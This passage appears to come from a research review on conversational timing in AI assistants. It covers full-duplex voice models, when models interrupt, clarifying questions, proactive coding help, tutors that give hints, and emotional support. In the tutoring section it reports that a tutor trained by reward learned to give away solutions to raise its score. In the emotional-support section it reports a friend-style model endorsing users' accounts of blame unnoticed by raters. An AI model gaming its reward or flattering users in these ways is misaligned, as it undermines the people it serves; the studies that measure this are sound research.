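On July 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main voice mode with a full-duplex model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms that the previous mode detected turns by silence, as Rudaz and colleagues had inferred. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while someone talks, and OpenAI says it will stay quiet if the user asks it to. Like the interaction model, it passes harder questions to another model, GPT-5.5 at launch.

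In matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the previous mode 75.7 percent of the time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a newsletter article, notes that OpenAI compared the model only with its own predecessor and published no measurements of delay. GPT-Live also had a stronger model behind it, so better answers may explain some of the preference.

OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1 in September. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. It also reports that the language-learning company Speak measured almost 80 percent fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems. Language learners are a demanding test because they often stop to search for a word. A longer silence threshold would also reduce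 interruptions, but it would delay replies to learners who had finished speaking. The announcement doesn't report whether the tutor became slower to reply.

Alibaba's Qwen team released a competing model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, on November 30, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model tracks the user's speech and its own speaking state on one timeline, and it can recover after it wrongly stops or talks over someone. It took its turn in 99.2 percent of smooth handovers and kept talking through 96.9 percent of users' backchannels (short acknowledgments such as "mm-hmm"). Scores this high suggest that tests of these basic cases no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

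### Talking while thinking

A model that reasons before answering creates a different timing problem, because the user finishes speaking and then hears nothing for several seconds. People who need time to think often say something to show that an answer is coming. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do the same.

One speech system has a part that reasons in text and a much smaller part that makes short spoken remarks about how the reasoning is going. The first remark comes immediately and restates the task, for example by saying that the system needs to work out how many fish disappeared from a pond. Later remarks come when the reasoning reaches an intermediate conclusion or when the user would otherwise hear silence. Once the answer is ready, the system cancels any remarks it has not yet begun.

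On spoken math problems, this cut the silence during reasoning from 12.82 seconds to 0.36. Accuracy on multi-step problems fell from 85.6 to 83.6 percent. The remarks also delayed the answer by 4.34 seconds, because the system finishes its current sentence before it gives the result. Without the rule for canceling and adding remarks, the delay was 19.92 seconds.

In a comparison of 50 examples, listeners preferred hearing the model think aloud to complete silence in 85.3 percent of judgments. The comparison doesn't show that these remarks work better than a simple "Let me think." The listeners also judged recorded answers to someone else's questions, and they might be less patient with four extra seconds of talk while waiting for answers to their own. Ao and colleagues consider such remarks unnecessary in short exchanges, and their system can't yet yield to a user who interrupts.

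### Training a model's timing

Developers can reward good timing directly. In *HiPLEX*, researchers trained Moshi with GRPO on recordings of pauses, turn endings, backchannels and interruptions. The table shows how often Moshi took the floor on the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench.

| Situation | Should Moshi take the floor? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has finished | Yes | 38.7% | 99.2% |
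| The user has interrupted | Yes | 77.2% | 95.5% |
| The user pauses, real recordings | No | 57.9% | 45.4% |
| The user pauses, synthetic recordings | No | 41.6% | 100% |

Moshi learned to reply when the user had finished, but it also began to interrupt at every pause in the synthetic recordings. These results come from one training run and may not be typical, but they show why a developer has to test pauses and turn endings together, as with a silence threshold.

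Training on timing can also damage what a model says. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPIRin* that rewarding timing through ordinary reinforcement learning on individual tokens made speech models repeat themselves and lose coherence. They instead group the whole vocabulary into two actions, speaking and silence, and reward only the choice between them. In terms of the formula above, this trains the first factor and leaves the second mostly alone, so the model gets better at entering a conversation without learning which remarks are worth making.

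### When the reason to speak is in the words

Sometimes an assistant should speak before the user pauses. A cook who says "I'll just pour water on the burning oil" needs a warning at once. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested whether models speak up in such cases. They wrote 40 monologues, typically about 50 seconds long, and made ten versions of each that differed in a single utterance, the trigger. One version had a neutral trigger for comparison. The others fell into three groups:

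- The speaker asks the model a question, makes the same request as a statement, or asks a rhetorical question that isn't meant for the model.
- The speaker can't recall a word, states a false fact, repeats a sentence, or describes a dangerous action they are about to take.
- The speaker says "that's all from me" but continues, or falls silent for 1.5 seconds.

The synthetic voice kept talking after the trigger in every version except the one with the silence. The researchers shortened the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so the model had almost no pauses to react to. They measured the speech-onset rate, the share of trials in which the model began a stretch of at least four words within four seconds of the trigger. The four-word minimum excludes backchannels, but it would also exclude a warning such as "Careful!"

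| Trigger | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7% | 10% |
| Question to the model | 15% | 34% |
| Forgotten word | 8% | 22% |
| False fact | 8% | 7% |
| Dangerous action | 10% | 16% |
| 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% |

Both models spoke more often when the speaker addressed them or stopped talking. Rhetorical questions had almost no effect, so the models were not just reacting to the form of a question. False facts and dangers also made little difference. PersonaPlex spoke six percentage points more often after dangers, which is about 12 of 200 trials. Versions of both models with extra training on turn-taking spoke up after at most 4 percent of false facts and dangers.

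The other three model families behaved differently. Nvidia's VoiceChat never spoke while the user was talking and spoke after 20 percent of the silences. MiniCPM-o 4.5 spoke in 98 percent of trials with a silence and at most 1 percent of those without one, so in this test it acted much like a silence detector, even though it can listen and speak at once. Raon-SpeechChat talked almost continuously. Its speaking rate was 41 or 42 percent after a neutral sentence, a false fact or a danger, and 68 percent after a silence.

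#### Opportunity, permission and knowledge

The models might have detected the problems but lacked a chance to speak. When Peng and colleagues added a silence after the trigger, Moshi spoke after 21 percent of false facts and dangers, compared with 12 percent of neutral sentences. PersonaPlex spoke about 80 percent of the time whatever the sentence contained. An opening request to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong didn't help either. PersonaPlex then spoke after 10 percent of false facts and 9 percent of neutral sentences, while Moshi spoke less often after false facts.

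The researchers then gave the models ten seconds of silence to respond. PersonaPlex spoke after 98 percent of the false facts, but only 15 percent of its replies challenged the claim. It spoke after every danger, but only 7 percent of its replies contained a warning. Moshi's rates were similarly poor, at 14 and 4 percent. The models usually continued with the topic.

Lack of knowledge probably explains part of this. In Ao and colleagues' comparison, Moshi answered only 9.2 and 7.3 percent of two sets of spoken factual questions correctly, so it often can't recognize a false claim. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and stay silent. Their study also has no human comparison, and many polite listeners wouldn't correct a wrong date in someone else's story, though most would warn a person about danger.

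### Timing and judgment in stronger models

Commercial models have far more knowledge than Moshi, but in tests they also seldom speak up. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime. These four correctly waited through 89 to 100 percent of users' pauses and continuing speech, but interrupted in only 0 to 9 percent of cases where a user was struggling or about to do something unsafe.

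However, counting interruptions doesn't measure whether they help the user. Moshi interrupted in 67.5 percent of these cases, more than any other model, but none of its interruptions gave the help or warning the user needed. Freeze-Omni, an open model, did best when both the interruption and its content had to be right, but it succeeded in only about 5 percent of cases.

*DuplexAct* also found poor judgment in models that were already speaking. A listener who says "Yeah, yeah" may want the speaker to hurry up. In such cases, the models correctly kept talking 85.4 percent of the time, but they shortened what they were saying in only 4.5 percent of the cases where they continued. Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 would count simply continuing after a "yeah" as a success.

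Instructions help with some kinds of timing but not with interruptions. *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six systems explicit rules about when to speak. When told to give backchannels, Gemini did so correctly in 50 percent of cases, up from 7.5 percent without the instruction. When told to interrupt for reasons such as a safety risk or a contradiction, it did so in 5.8 percent of cases, the same rate as without the instruction, and never for a safety risk or a false fact. The other systems followed the instruction to interrupt in 1.7 to 11.7 percent of cases.

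Some of these failures may come from the software around the model. *Instruct-FD* excludes GPT-Realtime because its interface doesn't let the model manage turn-taking by itself, and Thinking Machines argues that separate turn detectors prevent a model from interrupting when it hears a mistake. A commercial model that stays silent during a user's turn may therefore have had no chance to decide whether to speak. This explanation doesn't apply to Moshi and PersonaPlex, which can start talking at any moment.

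Timing and judgment about whether to speak are separate skills, and researchers measure timing much better. A recording shows exactly when each voice starts and stops, and different teams use the same benchmarks. However, many of the recordings are synthetic, and the delay score rewards starting too early. Tests of judgment are newer and mostly use obvious cases written by researchers or language models. In *DuplexAct*, 20 students checked a tenth of the cases, and the majority's choice matched the intended action in 97.9 percent of those they checked. Real conversations are less clear-cut, and participants in group chats disagreed about the best moment for a remark. None of the three studies of unprompted speech tested GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' interaction model, the systems whose makers most clearly promise that they can interrupt when needed.

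## How people respond when an assistant asks, interrupts or holds back

Most of the tests described so far score only the assistant's choice. Experiments with people can also show how that choice changes what the user does next. For example, a question that improves an answer may also make the user less careful about checking it.

### Checking an answer after clarifying questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people work through everyday decisions, such as choosing a car or planning a night in New York, with a simulated assistant. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got each recommendation immediately.

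Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week but can choose whether to install it personally or have someone else do it. Each participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty recommendation might be for a lock that the user can install personally, as they prefer, but that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the recommendation with them. The assistant asked about only two of the three parts, so the researchers could place an error either in a part it had asked about or in the one it hadn't.

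| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted when the error was in a part the assistant asked about | | 60% |
| Accepted when the error was in the other part | | 43% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
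| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions partly worked as intended. People who answered them felt better understood and asked for changes based on personal preference after 11 percent of recommendations, compared with 19 percent for people who answered none. But they also accepted more errors, mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted errors in the other part about as often as the people who had answered no questions.

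The questions made participants more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations. Participants did not get worse at telling the two apart. Without the questions, they accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with the questions, 24 points more often.

Whether this does harm depends on how much the questions improve the answers. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of errors the same in both groups, but a good question should prevent some. At the acceptance rates they found, users would accept fewer faulty answers overall if asking cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter.

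#### Why questions might reduce checking

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is grounding, in which a user answers a question, sees the answer reflected in the recommendation, and so has evidence that the assistant understood. The user may then treat that part of the task as settled, although the exchange shows only that the assistant understood the preference, not that the lock will arrive on time. The second is personalization. A paragraph that follows the user's own choice looks well considered, so the user may read it less critically.

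The design can't separate these two explanations, because both predict more acceptance in the parts the assistant asked about. Testing an assistant that already knew the user's preferences, and so could personalize its answer without asking, would help separate them. Familiarity may also play a part, since people can read faster about a topic they have just thought about. The researchers doubt that familiarity alone would make people feel less need to check.

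Some of the differences may also come from the setup. The review time excludes the time people spent answering the questions, so they may have done some of their thinking before the review. People who got no questions received a randomly chosen option for each preference, which gave them more reason to reject even a correct recommendation. They also named the planted error in 38 percent of faulty recommendations, compared with 30 percent for people who got questions, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the participants had to use the lock or the car afterward.

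The results cover only broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts they asked users about, or prompt users to compare a plan with their requirements. The researchers have not tested either remedy.

### Unprompted help with programming

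A clarifying question at least follows a request. Studies of programming assistants have tested what happens when the assistant speaks first.

In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also offered suggestions unprompted. Each student tried one of three versions of the second assistant. The basic version waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. Another version could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. A persistent version waited only 5 seconds and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

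| Version | Increase in tests passed over the ordinary assistant | Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version raised performance about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of the students who tried it preferred it. Students often called it distracting or annoying.

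The ordinary assistant couldn't see the student's code, while the others could, so some of the gain may come from students not having to copy code into the chat and explain it. One student complained that the ordinary assistant had no context for the task. A fairer comparison would use an assistant that reads the code but waits for a request.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared three versions of an assistant that used the same model and the same basic instructions. Eighteen students each tried one that only answered requests, one that also stepped in unprompted, and one that stepped in but used its own cursor and status messages to show what it was doing. The students took about 17 minutes per task, with no significant difference between versions. They spent 34.5 seconds making sense of each response from the version that only answered requests, and about 19 seconds on each response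 from the other two.

Students found the assistant that stepped in more disruptive, rating its disruption at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for the one that waited. With the visible cursor the rating was 3.8, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Some students also felt that the code was less their own, or that they understood it less well. The study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in speed, but it gives no evidence that faster reading led to faster work.

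### Which moments suit an interruption

The assistants in *Assistance or Disruption?* stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53 percent of these interventions, ignored or missed 35 percent, and found 12 percent disruptive. They responded best after pasting several lines of code (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent). Running a program is a bit like finishing a turn, because the programmer has done something and is waiting for a result. Comments were a less dependable signal because some students wrote them as notes to themselves.

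Inactivity was also a poor signal. Students said that when they stopped typing, they were often thinking hard, and that they wanted to try to solve the problem before asking for help. The designers had assumed that someone who stopped typing for 30 seconds was stuck or had attention to spare. Voice agents that treat silence as the end of a turn make a similar mistake.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work. An AI assistant offered to improve their code at three moments. The developers took up 52 percent of offers made just after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes, 46 percent after they wrote an ambiguous instruction, and 31 percent after they rejected an edit by the AI. They dismissed 62 percent of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one developer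 said these felt "like advertisement."

Both studies suggest that people welcome help more at a natural break in the work. But in the second study, the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a developer rejected an edit, it offered more help with that edit. The offers that developers accepted also didn't necessarily help them. Only 27 percent of the developers called the suggestions reliable, and the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day.

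### Hints instead of answers

A tutor may have to withhold what the student asks for so that the student does the next step. Tutoring is the best-tested case of letting the user lead because an exam that students take without the assistant gives a clear measure of success.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some worked without AI, some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the results:

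| Help during practice | Practice performance compared with no AI | Later exam, without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and then did worse without it. The hints largely prevented this loss. But students who got hints did no better on the exam than students who had practiced alone, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. A company that measured only how many problems students solved with its tutor would have greatly overestimated how much they learned.

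*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that the trial suggests, but doesn't establish, that a better design can prevent the harm. The trial could have missed a small difference in exam results, and the researchers controlled which chatbot students used, not how they thought while using it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

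### Training a tutor to hold back the solution

Developers can ask a model to give hints in a prompt, or they can train it to. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO in conversations with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. They chose math problems that the student could solve only 1 to 60 percent of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the problem again, and the tutor received the reward

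$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's new attempts that are correct. AI judges check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it helped in a suitable way. If they accept the conversation, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 and there is no penalty. Otherwise, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 0 and the tutor loses $\lambda$.

Suppose the student solves the problem 90 percent of the time after being told the answer and 60 percent of the time after getting hints. If the judges reject the first conversation and accept the second, the rewards are $0.9 - \lambda$ and 0.6, so hints earn more when $\lambda$ is above 0.3. The table shows the results for different penalties.

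| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |

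Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution almost every time. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this behavior and lowered the student's gain by only about 5 points. Larger penalties generally made the tutor more reserved and the student less successful, but the tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with 1, so a developer couldn't pick an exact level of restraint by setting $\lambda$.

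The simulated student tried the same problem again with the whole conversation in view, so a higher solve rate could come from copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a later test on new problems, and that they have not tried the tutor with real students.

#### Testing the student on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer raise the reward. Their simulated student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. The software hides everything the tutor said and leaves only the student's own messages, like an exam where students may bring notes but only in their own words. If the student's solve rate rises from $p_{\text{pre}}$ to $p_{\text{post}}$, the basic reward is

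$$\frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A rise from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5 because it is half of the possible improvement. If the tutor says something false or gives away the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty instead.

This penalty was necessary. Without the rules against false statements and giving away solutions, the trained tutor still revealed the solution in 61 percent of conversations, and the simulated student improved just as much. Revealing the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it.

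With the full reward, the largest model more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not explicitly target this. It also stopped assigning independent work. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students can manage alone, but the benefit comes after the current problem, when the model has already received its reward. Even a reward based on a whole conversation therefore does not account for restraint that helps the student a week later.

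Macina and colleagues tested their tutoring models on recorded teaching conversations and new simulated students. An automatic scorer rated their largest model's message above a human teacher's in 89 percent of cases, up from 82 percent before training. It remains unknown how much a real student would learn from the model's messages.

### Recent trials with real learners

In the largest recent trial, teachers controlled the AI's design. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to start using AI either immediately or a term later. Exam scores, mostly from supervised paper tests, rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analyzed by student and 0.26 when analyzed by class.

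Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. One told the chatbot to ask questions "instead of blurting out three paragraphs." Another rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot still gave too much away. The trial can't show that restraint caused the gain, because the instructors also built simulations, practice exams and tools for finding course materials, and the trial was too small to compare these designs.

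Other trials show that AI tutoring can work, but not how much a tutor should hold back. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with ordinary revision for British school science exams. Students assigned to the platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31 percent of all students dropped out before the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI-tutored and human-tutored groups made equivalent gains.

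*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tests timing more directly. Data science students wrote hints for other people's faulty programs. Those who saw an AI-written hint from the start averaged 4.75 on a later test, compared with 5.67 for those who saw it only after writing their own and 5.70 for those who got no AI help. With only 15 to 20 students in each group, these differences could be due to chance. But they resemble the Turkish results, where holding back also avoided a loss but produced no gain over working alone.

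Feedback on learners' own attempts may help them more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

### Advice and listening in emotional support

In emotional support, restraint often means listening before giving advice. The experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) reviewed conversations in which human volunteers supported a simulated client. They recommended giving advice more slowly and prioritizing reflective listening, in which the listener puts what the person has said or felt into words without steering them. One expert suggested turning tips into questions that let the client explore their own strengths.

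Language models give plenty of comfort as well as direction. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated replies to someone who had experienced verbal harassment, and they rated models' replies above people's for both validating emotions and suggesting action. *HEART* (2026) compared how often people and models used 15 counseling strategies. People varied their approach with the other person's mood and the conversation so far, while models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. Current models' weakness may be that they respond in much the same way whether a person needs comfort, a question or a plan.

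A model that mostly listened might not be popular. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) tested four roles for supporting caregivers, and participants rated the listening role lowest on every dimension. The paper suggests that people expect concrete guidance from an AI, so a practice that works for counselors may not work for a model. Raters who see only the next message may also undervalue reflective replies and clarifying questions.

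### When people like what doesn't serve them

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that ordinary ratings miss. They collected 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. When told to act like a friend, the model more often endorsed the writer's account of who was to blame and less often offered another way of seeing the situation. Telling it to act like a therapist had the opposite effect. Ordinary raters noticed only 60 percent of the endorsements that experts had confirmed, and they found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful.

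A developer who trained on such ratings would have little reason to choose one style over the other, even though the friend style might deepen a quarrel. Chi and colleagues call that risk plausible, but they didn't follow up with the writers. In a trial cited in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), up to 79 percent of participants followed a model's advice after a 20-minute session, but following it brought no measurable benefit to their well-being two to three weeks later.

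Ratings can also fail to reflect benefits. In the university trial, exam scores rose while course evaluations stayed about the same. In a separate survey, far more students said the AI had improved their experience than said it had made it worse, but only 41 percent of those invited responded.

People seem to judge an assistant accurately when they notice its drawbacks immediately. The students in *Need Help?* objected to constant suggestions, a problem that didn't show up in their test results. People's judgment is less reliable when the drawbacks are hidden or delayed, as when they overlook an error or fail to learn a skill. The CollabLLM user study and the simulator study with 283 people mainly measured satisfaction, time and preference, so neither could have detected such drawbacks.

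This doesn't mean an assistant should routinely withhold what people ask for. A student preparing for an exam has a reason to want hints, while someone who needs a spreadsheet formula before a meeting probably just wants the formula. Their requests may look the same, so briefly asking whether the person wants a hint or the answer would let them decide.
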